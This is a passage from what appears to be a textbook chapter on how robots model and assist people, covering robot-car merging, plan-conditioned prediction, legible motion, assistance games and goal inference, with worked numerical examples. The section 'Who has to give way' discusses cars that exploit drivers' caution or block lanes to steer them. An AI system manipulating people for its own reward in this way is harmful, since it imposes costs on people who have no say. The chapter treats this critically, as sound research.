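One such tendency is to look only one step ahead, like the person who takes a mug in the most comfortable way and then has to change grip at the shelf. In the handover study that Dragan summarises, the robot chose how to hold an object, and the participant took it and put it down at a target. Both aimed to keep the participant's arm comfortable. The robot predicted that the participant would pick the most comfortable grip at that moment, so it held the object in a way that would make this grip comfortable at the target too. The following example uses invented discomfort scores.

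| Robot holds the mug by | Person grips | Discomfort at handover | Discomfort at shelf | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| handle | rim | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| handle | base | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| rim | base | 2 | 2 | 4 |

A robot that expects a perfect collaborator will hold the mug by the handle, because it predicts that the person will grip the base, for a total of 3. A short-sighted person takes the rim instead, and the total is 7. If the robot predicts this, it holds the rim itself, which leaves only the base, and the total is 4. The robot therefore achieves a better handover by expecting people to plan badly than by expecting them to plan well. Comfort varies from person to person, and in *Learning Human Ergonomic Preferences for Handovers*, by Bestick, Pandya and colleagues, the robot estimates each person's preferences from how they take the objects it offers.

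### People with aims of their own

Other drivers don't share a robot car's aims. They want to reach their own destinations, and a car that expected them to brake whenever braking would help it would soon have an accident. The usual model for such cases is the best responder. It assumes that the person takes the robot's plan as fixed and does whatever is best for themselves:

U_H\*(U_R) = the plan U_H that maximises R_H(x, U_R, U_H)

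The robot then picks the plan that gives it the highest reward once the person has responded:

U_R\* = the plan U_R that maximises R_R(x, U_R, U_H\*(U_R))

For every plan it considers, the robot computes the person's best response and uses it to evaluate the plan. It then carries out the first action of the plan it chooses, observes what happens, and repeats the calculation. Game theorists call this setup a leader-follower game. It is much easier to solve than the full game because the person doesn't try to influence the robot in return.

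*Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) presents a car that plans in this way. It models a driver's utility function as a weighted sum of features, such as the distance to other cars and to the lane boundaries, and estimates the weights by inverse reinforcement learning. The car waited and merged behind the driver when it treated them as a moving obstacle, but merged in front when it planned with the response model, because it predicted that they would brake. With this model, the car also blocked two lanes to get a driver to move into the third.

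Some of the car's behaviour looks like signalling, although the researchers didn't program any signals. At a four-way stop where the car's reward was higher if the human driver went first, it backed up slightly. This made it safer for the driver to go, so the car predicted that going was the driver's best response. In a driving simulator with real people, the car got a significantly higher reward when it planned using their predicted responses than when it treated them as obstacles. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) extended the method to drivers whose utilities the car has to estimate on the road, partly by provoking informative reactions.

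### Whether to merge

Those equations assume that the person always chooses the best response, but drivers sometimes make mistakes. If the robot models the driver as noisily rational instead, its decision to merge can depend on how often the driver makes them. Suppose a robot car can merge in front of a driver or wait. If it merges and the driver slows down, the driver gets −1 and the car gets +5. If it merges and the driver doesn't slow down, the driver gets −50 and the car gets −200. If the car waits, it gets −2 whatever the driver does.

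The driver's two options differ by 49 points, so

P(slow | merge) = 1 / (1 + exp(−49β))

value of merging = 5 × P(slow | merge) − 200 × (1 − P(slow | merge))

| Model of the driver | Chance of slowing | Value of merging | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle at constant speed | 0 | −200 | wait |
| Perfect best responder | 1 | 5 | merge |
| Noisy, β = 0.1 | 0.993 | about 3.5 | merge |
| Noisy, β = 0.05 | 0.921 | about −11 | wait |

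With either value of β, the driver's most likely reaction by far is to slow down, but the chance that they don't rises from 0.7% to 7.9%. This changes the decision, because the car should merge only if it is at least 96.6% sure that the driver will slow down, which requires a β of about 0.07 or more. A modest error in β can therefore make the car merge when it is too risky. A car that predicts only the most likely reaction does even worse, because it merges in both cases.

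### Modelling motives or predicting moves

A best-response planner needs the driver's utility function. Another approach is to train a neural network to predict the driver's actions directly from the situation and the car's plan, without modeling motives. Swamy, Schulz and colleagues compared the two approaches in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human-robot interaction, 2019). They simulated the driver because tests with real drivers would have been expensive and dangerous. Simulation also let them control exactly how wrong each model was.

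The robot car started in the middle lane of a three-lane road, ahead of the human car, which was in the middle or left lane. Further on, two trucks blocked the middle and right lanes. The robot could get the most reward by merging into the left lane in front of the human, who would slow down to make space. It could also let the human pass and merge behind, but that would take longer.

The simulated human planned five steps ahead, weighing progress against closeness to other cars, closeness to the lane edges, harsh control and leaving the road. They also knew the robot's actual plan and responded to it. The theory-of-mind robot assumed all of this correctly and had to learn only how much weight the human gave each factor. The black-box robot used a network to predict the human's plan. Both robots first learned from recordings of the human driving with nobody else around. Another robot had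 no model of the human and learned by trial and error which of its own actions worked well.

| Robot | Further training data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind | the human near a car at constant speed | merged in front from the start, then improved |
| Black box | the same | kept letting the human pass |
| Black box | its own encounters with the human | kept letting the human pass |
| Black box | its own encounters, plus those of a robot that already knew how the human reacts | caught up, with about ten times as much data |
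| No human model | its own trial and error | never caught up, with several orders of magnitude more data |

Before the further training, the theory-of-mind and black-box robots predicted nearly the same behaviour, except for how the human would respond if the robot moved closer. The black-box robot's network had only been trained on data of the human alone, so the robot's plan barely changed its predictions. The theory-of-mind robot's model included a term for avoiding collisions, so it predicted that the human would slow down, even though it had no examples of this.

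The robot in the third row of the table learned from its own interactions with people, but it started out predicting that the human wouldn't make room. It therefore never tried to merge in front and never collected any examples of the human making room, so more practice of the same kind couldn't help. The successful black-box robot avoided this problem only because Swamy and colleagues gave it examples from a robot that already behaved well, which a designer would not normally have. They suggest that recordings of people interacting with other people might be used instead.

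The theory-of-mind robot had an advantage in this test because its assumptions about the simulated human were true. Swamy and colleagues therefore changed the human in eight ways. Some versions had blind spots, planned only one step ahead, or panicked and stopped when a car came close. An aggressive version wanted to stay in front of the robot. The theory-of-mind robot still did better at first with all eight versions. The black-box robot caught up in most cases given enough data, but it never did better.

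The theory-of-mind robot's predictions were not always better, though. It merged because it wrongly predicted that the aggressive driver would slow down a lot. The merge paid off later because the robot spent the rest of the trip in a clear lane. With a correct prediction, it would have judged the merge not worthwhile, because it planned only a short way ahead and would not have counted that later benefit. An earlier version of the experiment had shown more simply that wrong predictions can lead to good plans. There the robot came up behind the human and its goal was to get them out of the way. Nearly any prediction, even a random one, led to the right plan, because most wrong predictions also had the human leaving the lane.

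So accuracy alone doesn't determine whether a prediction is useful. With the aggressive driver, the car was lucky that its error favoured merging, because merging happened to score well in that simulation. In the merging example above, the same error would lose it 200 points whenever the driver didn't slow down. Swamy and colleagues themselves expect black-box models to usually perform better in the end if they have enough of the right data.

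To test how well the models transferred, they also trained the robots with the original human and tested them with the altered ones. The theory-of-mind robot generally did better here too. Some of the altered humans drove more slowly, which made it easier to merge in front of them, and the robot took advantage of this. The black-box robot's predictions got worse because the slower drivers were unlike anything in its training data. These results come from simulated drivers in a single task, which the researchers chose so that influencing the human would matter. The reasons each method failed are more likely to carry over to real roads than the size of the gap in performance.

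### Predictors that take the plan as input

Driving researchers now have large collections of recordings of people merging, yielding and refusing to yield, data that Swamy's network lacked. Predictors trained on these recordings often work like language models. SMART, which several recent planners use, cuts each car's motion into short pieces and predicts them one at a time, as a language model predicts words. To find out how other cars would react to a plan, the planner replaces the robot car's predicted pieces with the planned ones. Each car's next predicted piece depends on what all the cars have done so far, so the other cars' predicted motion responds to the plan.

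A predictor can go wrong if it instead receives the robot car's whole future path at once and predicts the other cars' behavior from it. *MotionLM* (2023) calls this method "acausal" and the previous one "temporally causal". The acausal predictions were slightly more accurate on recorded traffic, with a miss rate of 13.4% compared with 13.8%, but *MotionLM* recommends the causal version for judging whether a plan is safe. In recordings, a car that merges into a gap usually does so because the gap was opening, so a predictor given the whole path can treat the merge as evidence that the other driver had already decided to make room. That inference is unjustified when the merge comes from the robot car's planner, because a planned merge isn't evidence of what the other driver has decided.

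The step-by-step method only partly solves this problem, because human drivers also respond to cues that the recordings don't contain. Suppose half of all drivers make room 99.5% of the time and the other half 80% of the time, and people can tell them apart by a glance or a wave. People use these cues to decide when to merge, so 95% of recorded merges are in front of the more obliging drivers. As a result, drivers make room in 98.5% of the recorded merges. If the robot car can't see the cues and merges in front of anyone, drivers will make room only 90% of the time. With the payoffs from the merging example, the car would estimate that merging is worth about +2 when its true value is −16.

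*Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) argues that conditioning a prediction on an action doesn't establish how others would respond to an action that nobody took. Robots have an advantage over most subjects of causal research because their designers can tell them to act differently and see what happens. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Social Navigation Signals in Corridor Scenarios* (2026) applies causal methods to a robot's signals to people in a corridor, comparing a naive estimate of their effect with an adjusted one from the same data. Trying out signals in a corridor is fairly harmless, but making a car merge at random to see who brakes would be dangerous.

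Until recently, it was unclear whether better predictions improve driving. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) gave planners perfect knowledge of what other vehicles would do, and they drove no better. Many of them were choosing among plans so poor that a simple lane-following program drove better. Knowing that another driver will slow down doesn't help a planner that has no good plan for merging.

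The following year, some of the same researchers addressed this in *INTERACT* (Distelzweig, Look and colleagues, 2026). They assume that drivers react to what a car is evidently trying to do, such as merge slowly or quickly, and hardly at all to the exact curve it follows. Their planner picks five different manoeuvres and predicts the other vehicles' reaction once for each. It then improves each manoeuvre by testing 240 small variations against the same prediction. Predicting the reaction to each variation separately would take 1,200 predictions per plan instead of five.

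A variation that strays too far from the original manoeuvre would provoke a different reaction, so the planner subtracts a penalty for distance:

score = quality of the plan, given the predicted reaction − λ × average distance from the original manoeuvre

When Distelzweig and colleagues set λ to 0, the car made faster progress, but its score for avoiding near-collisions fell by 6 to 7 points out of 100. The optimiser found plans that looked good only because the other cars in the prediction were still reacting to a different plan.

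They also tested how much the plan-conditioned predictions contributed, by swapping them for simpler ones.

| Predictions | Change in score, 30 lane-change scenarios | Change in score, broader set of hard scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, ignoring the car's plan | −4.4 | +0.1 |
| Everyone keeps their present speed | −3.8 | −1.2 |

The full method scored 89.1 and 85.4 out of 100. Taking the car's own plan into account therefore helped where the car had to get others to make room, and made no difference elsewhere. In the lane changes, the learned predictor that ignored the plan did no better than assuming constant speed. It lost points because the car made less progress, which is a mild form of freezing, not because the car crashed.

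*Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* may also have been too pessimistic about prediction. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) looked inside trained driving networks and replaced their wrong predictions about nearby vehicles with correct ones. The networks then often planned a safer route or speed. In near-collisions, they had attended to the dangerous vehicle too late. The result suggests that some planners can use good predictions, although an improvement in the networks' internal plans is weaker evidence than an improvement in actual driving would be.

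Plan-conditioned prediction can also make a car drive too aggressively. In *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*, Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026) warn that if a planner moves first and relies on others to react, it will tend to predict that they'll get out of its way. They tested five planners, 20 times each, on a simulated motorway on-ramp with other drivers who ranged from cooperative to uncooperative.

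| Planner | Collisions | Average time to merge |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions ignore the car's plan | 10% | 11.5 s |
| Predictions based only on the car's previous plan | 25% | 7.8 s |
| Single most likely reaction to each plan | 20% | 7.5 s |
| Several possible reactions, with fixed probabilities | 15% | 9.1 s |
| Several possible reactions, with probabilities updated as each plan unfolds | 0% | 8.3 s |

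The third planner makes the mistake described in the merging example. It treats the most likely reaction as certain, so it merges in front of drivers who will probably slow down but may not. The last planner, which Mustafa and colleagues propose, also considers less likely reactions and can favour moves that will show whether a driver is cooperative. With only 20 runs each, the planners can't be ranked precisely. A planner that crashes 14% of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of completing 20 runs without a crash. But the table does show that predicting reactions can be more dangerous than ignoring them if the car is overconfident in its predictions.

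Both planners keep an explicit model of other drivers. Swamy's robot without one did badly, but that approach has become competitive with enough simulated practice. Distelzweig and colleagues report that TerraZero, a driving policy that learned by self-play and makes no explicit predictions, beat INTERACT by 1 point on ordinary scenarios and by 12.6 on a set of 80 unusual ones. It lost by 7.8 on the full set of 335 scenarios that includes those 80. All these tests used simulated traffic, and a policy trained with simulated drivers may adapt to habits that real drivers don't have.

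By contrast, nobody has millions of recordings of people making breakfast around a household robot, and having the robot practise with a real cook is slow and annoys the cook. For now, this lack of data and practice favours models with some built-in knowledge of what people want, such as that the cook doesn't like to bump into things. Such a model also needs far less data to adapt to a new cook.

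### What people make of the robot

The best-response model assumes that the person knows the robot's plan. In reality they have to guess it from what the robot has done so far, and they may guess wrong. Dragan models this guessing with the same mathematics that robots use to infer people's goals. The person expects the robot to act roughly sensibly, and updates their belief about its goal as they watch:

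b_H′(θ_R) ∝ b_H(θ_R) × P_H(U_R | x, θ_R)

Here b_H is the person's belief about the robot, and θ_R is whatever they don't know about it, such as which jar it is reaching for. The robot can then choose what roboticists call legible motion, which makes the person's belief in its true goal as strong as possible.

Suppose the salt and the sugar are side by side, and a robot arm is reaching for the salt. Someone watching compares how much effort the arm seems to waste under each goal. Halfway along the direct path, it has wasted nothing if its goal is the salt and 0.5 if its goal is the sugar. With β = 1 and equal starting probabilities, the watcher is 62% sure that the goal is the salt. If the arm instead swings out to the salt's side, it wastes 0.5 if its goal is the salt and 3 if its goal is the sugar. The watcher is now 92% sure and can reach for the sugar without a collision. In an experiment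 Dragan reports, participants identified an arm's goal sooner when it exaggerated its movement to one side.

The most efficient movement is therefore not always the most helpful. A person who already knows the goal expects the direct path and may find a detour confusing. The robot also has to limit the exaggeration, since a wider swing makes the goal clearer but takes longer and gets in the way.

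The same reasoning applies to the order of a robot's jobs. Suppose it has to fetch milk, flour and a muffin tin from different parts of the kitchen. If the shortest route starts with the milk, and the flour and tin could then come in either order, the cook can't tell where the robot is going next. If the robot starts with the tin instead, only one order makes sense for the rest, so the cook can plan around it after seeing the first step. Dragan reports that people seemed to find it easier to coordinate with robots that planned this way, even though the routes were slightly longer. People also judge how confident a robot is and how heavy its load is from the timing of its arm movements, which designers may not intend.

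A robot can also try to infer what someone believes about it. A person who walks in a wide arc around a robot arm may be heading for the far side of the room, or may think that the arm could swing out at any moment. In the second case, the robot could reassure them by moving more predictably. In *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, Brooks and Szafir (2019) tested whether people's movements reveal such beliefs. They had 102 online participants steer a figure across a grid past a virtual robot, which stood still, moved at random, headed for a fixed spot or chased them. A program compared each path with the paths that would make sense under each belief about the robot.

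The participants' movements revealed something about their beliefs, though the inference could be noisy. The test was also easier than a real encounter, because the researchers told participants how the robot would behave and checked that they had understood. Every participant therefore held one of four known beliefs and had no reason to change it. A visitor meeting a kitchen robot for the first time might believe almost anything about it, and will revise that belief within seconds.

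### Who has to give way

In the merging example, the car gets its 5 points because the driver would rather brake and lose 1 point than crash and lose 50. Nearly everyone would make the same choice, even if they thought the car was rude or shouldn't go first. A car that plans around people's best responses can therefore take advantage of their caution, and more accurate predictions let it do so more often.

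*Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) acknowledges that a car that optimises its own reward "can implicitly manipulate" what human drivers do. In a simulation in *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023), the car infers that the driver behind it wants to go fast, then deliberately slows down to block them until they change lanes. The purpose is to sort traffic by speed, and the driver may well be better off, but they have no say in it.

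Sadigh argues in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* that influence is normal and useful. Human drivers nudge into a lane to get others to slow down, and a car that models its influence can steer interactions towards safer outcomes. A car affects people even if it ignores its influence. For example, one that never merges holds up the drivers behind it. This is a good argument for predicting people's responses, but it doesn't show that the car should use its predictions mainly to benefit its own passengers. In the 2016 simulator study, the reported benefit was a higher reward for the robot.

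A more direct answer is to change what the car is trying to achieve. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, add a charge for the inconvenience it causes:

total cost = car's own cost + λ × max(0, driver's cost − driver's cost in the alternative)

In simulation, a car with a higher λ left a larger gap when it merged in front of another driver. If that driver was going a little faster, the car merged behind them instead. Sun and colleagues also found that adding a courtesy term brought predicted paths closer to those of real drivers in traffic recordings, so human drivers seem to plan with some courtesy.

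In the merging example with β = 0.1, the driver loses about 1.4 points on average if the car merges, counting the small chance of a crash. If the alternative is an undisturbed drive, the car will still merge unless λ is above about 4. Whether that is too selfish depends on how one driver's points compare with another's, which can't be determined from their behaviour. Doubling all the driver's rewards while halving β would predict the same choices but double the courtesy penalty. Designers can estimate λ from how human drivers behave, as Sun and colleagues do, or set it higher, but either way they are deciding how much to value other people's time.

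Designers also have to choose which alternative to compare the robot car's behavior with. Sun and colleagues consider three: the robot car isn't there, it does everything it can to help the driver, or it keeps driving as it was. Suppose a driver wants to turn right into the path of a robot car coming from the left. Under the first two alternatives, the courteous car slows down and lets the driver go first. Under the third, the robot car goes first, because the driver would have had to wait anyway. The third seems fair to the car's passengers, but it rewards a car for having driven assertively up to that point.

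Hoffman and colleagues note that people adapt to a robot's behaviour, so anything it infers about them soon goes out of date. If robot cars routinely cut in because drivers brake, drivers may learn to close the gap and become like the aggressive driver in Swamy's simulation.

The robot may also change what people want. The equations in this section treat θ_H as fixed, but a robot that helps someone every day affects their habits. If it gets out the omelette pan each morning because the cook made omelettes last week, the cook may keep making omelettes because the pan is already out, and the robot will count each one as more evidence that the cook prefers them. A courtesy term wouldn't prevent this, because it measures the cook's inconvenience using the robot's estimate of preferences that the robot has helped to form.

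## Acting and asking while the goal is uncertain

After the cook takes the flour, the robot's belief is 47.4% pancakes, 47.4% muffins and 5.3% an omelette. It could now act on its best guess, do something that helps with several dishes, wait, ask, or try to get the cook to reveal the dish. To choose between these, it needs to know what each action would be worth for each dish. Suppose the payoffs are as follows:

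| Action | Pancakes | Muffins | Omelette | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light the hob | +10 | −6 | +10 | 2.4 |
| Heat the oven | −6 | +10 | −6 | 1.6 |
| Fetch the milk | +4 | +4 | +1 | 3.8 |

An action's expected value is the sum of its payoffs for each dish, each multiplied by the probability of that dish, so lighting the hob is worth 0.474 × 10 − 0.474 × 6 + 0.053 × 10 = 2.4. Fetching the milk has the highest expected value, even though it isn't the best action for any of the three dishes. A robot that chose the best action for the most likely dish would therefore never fetch the milk.

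The payoffs determine how sure the robot should be before it commits. If we ignore omelettes, lighting the hob is better than fetching the milk once pancakes are more than 62.5% likely. If a wrong guess lost 1 point instead of 6, about 45% would be enough.

If the robot asks and the answer settles the dish, it can take the best action and score 10 points. Asking therefore adds up to 10 − 3.8 = 6.2 points, and the robot should ask if interrupting the cook loses fewer points than that. Many questions add less. The cook would answer yes to "Is it an omelette?" only 5% of the time, and after a no the robot would still fetch the milk, so this question adds about 0.5 points. "Do you need the hob or the oven?" adds the full 6.2, although the robot may still not know whether the dish is pancakes or an omelette.

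The robot can also learn by waiting. With the likelihoods from the earlier example, there is a 29% chance that the cook takes a pan next, which would make lighting the hob worth 8.7. If the cook takes anything else, the best option is the oven, worth 4.2. Waiting for one step and then acting is therefore worth about 5.5 on average, minus any loss from the delay. But the robot can usually watch the cook while it fetches the milk, so it often doesn't have to choose between helping and learning.

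### Acting on the whole belief

The calculation in the table extends to longer tasks. For each action a, the robot averages over the goals g:

expected cost of a = Σ b(g) × Q(g, a)

Here Q(g, a) is the total cost of taking action a now and acting well afterwards, if the goal is g. Roboticists have used this rule for shared control, where a person steers a robot remotely and the robot helps without being told what the person is reaching for. If a mug and a bowl are both on the left of the table, the arm can help by moving left before it knows which one the person wants.

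Q is hard to compute if the robot has to consider everything it might learn later. A common shortcut, hindsight optimization, assumes that the robot will know the goal right after its next action. This makes planning fast enough for a moving arm. But the robot then never acts only to gather information. In the kitchen, it might fetch the milk, but it would never ask a question, because it always expects to learn the answer a moment later anyway.

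In *Human-Robot Shared Workspace Collaboration via Hindsight Optimization*, Pellegrinelli, Admoni and colleagues tested the shortcut on a robot that worked beside people instead of under their control. The person tied ribbons around four gift boxes while the robot stamped the lids, and they got in each other's way if they chose the same box. Each of the 28 participants, two of whom the researchers later excluded, worked with three versions of the robot. The first stamped the boxes in a fixed order. The second waited until it was 50% sure which box the person was going for, then committed to a different one. The third acted on its probabilities for all the boxes and kept updating them as it moved.

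Collisions happened in 12 of 26 trials with the fixed order, 8 with the robot that committed, and none with the robot that used the whole belief. People also waited less with the robot that used the whole belief than with the fixed-order robot (0.5 seconds compared with 1.6). However, the robot that used the whole belief was the slowest, taking 65 seconds to do its stamping, compared with 46 and 57 seconds for the other two. People gave lower ratings after a collision, but otherwise they didn't rate any version significantly higher than the others.

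The robot that committed to a box also stopped tracking the person's goal after choosing it. Some of the third robot's advantage may therefore come from continuing to track the goal, which a robot that acts on its best guess could also do.

### Assistance games

An assistance game leaves out the shortcut. The person and the robot both try to maximize the person's total reward, although only the person knows θ_H:

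J = E[Σ γᵗ × R(x, u_H, u_R; θ_H)]

where E is an average over everything that might happen, t counts the steps, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The person can choose actions based on θ_H, while the robot has to rely on what it has seen so far.

In this game, the robot doesn't need a separate rule for asking questions. A question is another action, which lowers the reward a little now and leads to better help later. The person also has a reason to be informative, since a slightly slower action that shows the robot what they want can raise the total reward for both.

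Solving the game takes a lot of computation because the robot needs a good action for every possible history, and the number of histories grows exponentially with the length of the task. The robot must also interpret the person's actions based on how the person chooses them, which may depend in turn on how the robot will respond. Designers can remove this circular dependence by fixing a model of the person. The robot then has a single-agent planning problem, a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), but large POMDPs are also intractable.

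Even very short games are hard to solve. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied a game in which each round consists of one action by the person and one reply by the assistant. With three dishes and ten actions for each player, there are 10³ × 10¹⁰ = 10¹³ pairs of policies. They proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best pair's reward in the long run, unless the problem classes RP and NP are the same, which computer scientists believe they are not. They also gave the first efficient algorithms that provably reach this limit. But the guarantee holds only if the person follows an algorithm too, and people who are cooking won't do that. The limit is also a worst case. Real goals usually have some structure that makes them easier to guess. For example, most houses have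 four walls and a roof.

### Building a house from an unknown plan

Until recently, researchers had only solved assistance games with about ten or twenty possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) studied one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In a simplified version of Minecraft, a person and an assistant build a house in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, using ten types of block (counting air). Only the person can see the plan of the house. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns both players a point, and each incorrect one loses them a point.

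The first attempt used PPO, a standard algorithm that learns by trial and error. An assistant that knows nothing about the house mostly places the wrong blocks, so early in training it mainly learned to do very little. Even the best of many PPO versions built only 7% of the house.

AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from choosing an action. It trains a neural network to produce four things from the history of the game:

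- the probability of each block type at each position in the finished house
- the probability of each action the person might take next
- promising actions for the assistant
- the total reward to expect from here on

The assistant then searches through possible futures, using the first output to estimate the reward and drawing the person's moves from the second. This extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go. AlphaZero used the known rules of each game to work out what a move would lead to and who had won, but the assistant has to predict both the person's moves and what counts as success.

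The network stores about 11,000 numbers, one for each block type at each position, rather than a probability for each house. It recalculates these numbers after every action, so a single block placed by the person can change its prediction for a whole wall.

| Assistant | House completed | Simulated person's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
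| Best PPO version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The assistant did just as well in this test when it picked actions straight from the network without searching, so the search seems to matter mainly during training.

To practise, the assistant also needs a model of the person. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded only 18 building sessions by five people and compared several models with them. After five minutes, real people had finished 42% of a house. Two models that maximized reward, one of them an approximation of noisy rationality, had finished 96–97%. A model that imitated the recordings had finished 17%, because its small errors accumulated. The best model, which combined imitation with planning, had finished 44%. Assistants that practised with the reward-maximizing models were the least helpful to the other simulated people. This is some of the clearest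 evidence that noisy rationality can be a poor model for a robot helper to use, at least in long tasks where people are far from optimal.

Laidlaw and colleagues then used the better model of the person to compare AssistanceZero with an assistant that learned by imitating a human helper. The imitator built 3% of the house and AssistanceZero 26%. Sixteen people then built a house alone and with each of three helpers, in random order. They rated the imitator's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and an experienced human player's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the person removed one or two blocks, it removed the rest of the extra blocks itself.

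An enormous number of goals is therefore no longer a reason to dismiss assistance games. Helping in a kitchen would still be harder, because this assistant could practise in a simulator that runs about 100 times as fast as Minecraft and could undo a misplaced block with a single action. The assistant also could not ask questions, so it learned about the house only by watching.

### When the robot can't take a hint

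Even with only two possible goals, a robot can fail if it assumes that the person acts as though they were alone. Inverse planning usually makes this assumption. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* demonstrates the problem with a person and a robot building a shape out of blocks. They have stacked one block on another, and each will add one more, with the person going first. The goal is either a short shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top.

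Suppose the robot gives the short shape a probability of b = 0.3. The person does want the short shape, so they put a block at the side. Anyone who wanted the short shape would do this, but someone who wanted the tall one could add its two blocks in either order and would start at the side half the time. The robot's new belief in the short shape is

b / (b + ½ × (1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b) = 0.46

The tall shape is still more likely, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape. If the person puts their block on top, the robot becomes certain of the tall shape and adds the missing block at the side. So the person gets the tall shape whatever they do, and this happens whenever b starts below one third. A higher β doesn't help, because both first moves are equally good for the tall shape however carefully the person chooses.

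The paper calls this limit an inference ceiling. It appears whenever every good first action for the true goal is also a good first action for another goal. If there are k good actions for the true goal and m for the other, the robot's belief in the true goal can rise no higher than

m × b / (m × b + k × (1 − b))

When the two goals share all their good actions, k equals m and the robot learns nothing.

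The ceiling disappears if the robot expects the person to think about how it will react. Suppose someone wants the tall shape. If they start at the side, the robot will be unsure and may add another side block, whereas starting on top makes their goal obvious. They should therefore start on top, so the robot can infer that someone who starts at the side wants the short shape.

Suppose two correct blocks earn 2 points, two wrong ones lose 2, and one of each earns nothing. The person expects the robot to interpret their move literally, as above, and then choose its own move with β = 1. For someone who wants the tall shape, starting on top is worth 1.76 points and starting at the side is worth 1.08. For someone who wants the short shape, they are worth −0.24 and 0.92. If people always take the better option, a side block raises the robot's belief in the short shape from 30% to 100%. If they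 choose noisily with β = 3, it rises to 79%, which is still enough for the robot to build the right shape.

In some games, one round of this reasoning is enough to find the best possible strategy. This requires that each goal have actions of its own and that the person lose nothing by using them. The calculation is then quick, because the work is proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions for each player. Cooking often doesn't meet the first condition, because recipes share so many steps.

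The main objection is that real people may not signal. Some people who want the tall shape will start at the side without thinking about the robot, and a robot that expects signals will misread them. If 30% of people want the short shape, the two robots build the right shape this often:

| | Nobody signals | Everybody signals |
|---|---|---|
| Robot that takes actions literally | 70% | 70% |
| Robot that expects signals | 65% | 100% |

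In this example, the robot does better by expecting signals if more than one in seven of the people who want the tall shape deliberately start on top. If only 10% of people wanted the short shape, that share would need to be almost four in five. Expecting signals is therefore riskier when the robot already has good reason to favor one goal.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* replies that a robot that responds strongly to people's actions gives them more control, even if its model of them is inaccurate. This is plausible for a robot that someone uses every day, because after one wrong shape they can learn to start on top, whereas practice would not help them correct the literal robot. But the paper contains only calculations, so it provides no evidence about how many people signal without instruction or how fast they would learn.

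### Getting the cook to show the dish

A robot can also arrange things so that the person's next action is revealing even if they aren't trying to signal. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* uses the term critical decision point for a situation in which people with different goals would do different things next. To find such points, the robot compares the actions it would expect under each pair of goals:

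M(s, H) = Σ D(π_i, π_j), summed over all pairs of goals i and j

Here s is the situation, H is the history so far, π_i gives the probability of each next action under goal i, and D measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. A situation is a critical decision point if M is above a chosen threshold.

At the start of breakfast, every cook cracks an egg, so M is 0. Suppose that once the ingredients are ready, the cook must take either a pan or a muffin tin. Someone making pancakes takes the pan 90% of the time, someone making muffins 10%, and someone making an omelette 95%. If D is the difference between the probabilities for two goals, adding D over the three pairs of goals gives M = 0.8 + 0.05 + 0.85 = 1.7.

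The cooking robot looks four moves ahead, alternating between its own moves and the cook's. It considers only the five most likely actions for each move, which leaves at most 625 possible futures. It prefers futures in which its own actions suit many recipes and its belief about the dish changes a lot. It then takes the first step of the best future, watches what the cook does, and plans again.

These two preferences support each other. If the robot does the steps that many recipes share, such as fetching water or a spoon, it leaves fewer of them for the cook, who soon has to do something more specific to the recipe. The robot therefore steers the cook mostly by being useful, which seems less objectionable than blocking a lane to make a driver move over.

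In simulations with 30 recipes, an average dish took 18.7 steps if nobody made a mistake. The team needed 0.7 extra steps with this method, 7.0 with a robot that mainly tried to gain information, and 9.5 with one that looked for critical decision points without considering the history. It needed 11.0 with Bayesian Delegation, which infers the goal from the cook's actions without trying to influence them. The new method still made its last wrong guess about halfway through, so much of its benefit probably came from choosing actions that did no harm if the guess was wrong.

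The simulated cooks made this easier than it would be in a real kitchen. They never made mistakes or changed their minds, they took strict turns with the robot, and neither side could wait. A real cook could wait while the robot did all the shared steps, revealing nothing about the goal. In two trials with a physical arm, the new method needed one and three extra steps, while the others needed seven to ten, but one of the researchers played the cook.

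The same idea worked in a game of hide-and-seek, where the robot sees its opponent only some of the time. The hider follows one of several routes, without the robot knowing which, and runs away when it spots the robot. The robot first works out where the routes diverge. It shows itself to drive the hider towards such a place, then moves out of sight so the hider returns to its route, and watches which way it turns. In all four simulated environments, this strategy caught the hider sooner than searching at random or chasing it. With real robots it took 27 time steps on average, and the other two strategies took 39 and 24 steps longer. Again a researcher controlled the hider and followed a set route. The strategy depends on the hider returning to its original plan after an escape, and a person who had just seen the seeker might well choose a new one.

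### When to ask

Asking the cook a question can reveal the goal in seconds, faster than steering them through several steps. But it can interrupt someone who is counting spoonfuls or talking to somebody else, and some people can't easily answer aloud. Even a clear answer may leave out much of what the robot needs to know. A cook who says "oatmeal" hasn't told the robot whether to use milk or water, or which toppings to fetch. A robot in a real home will probably need to both listen to people and watch what they do.

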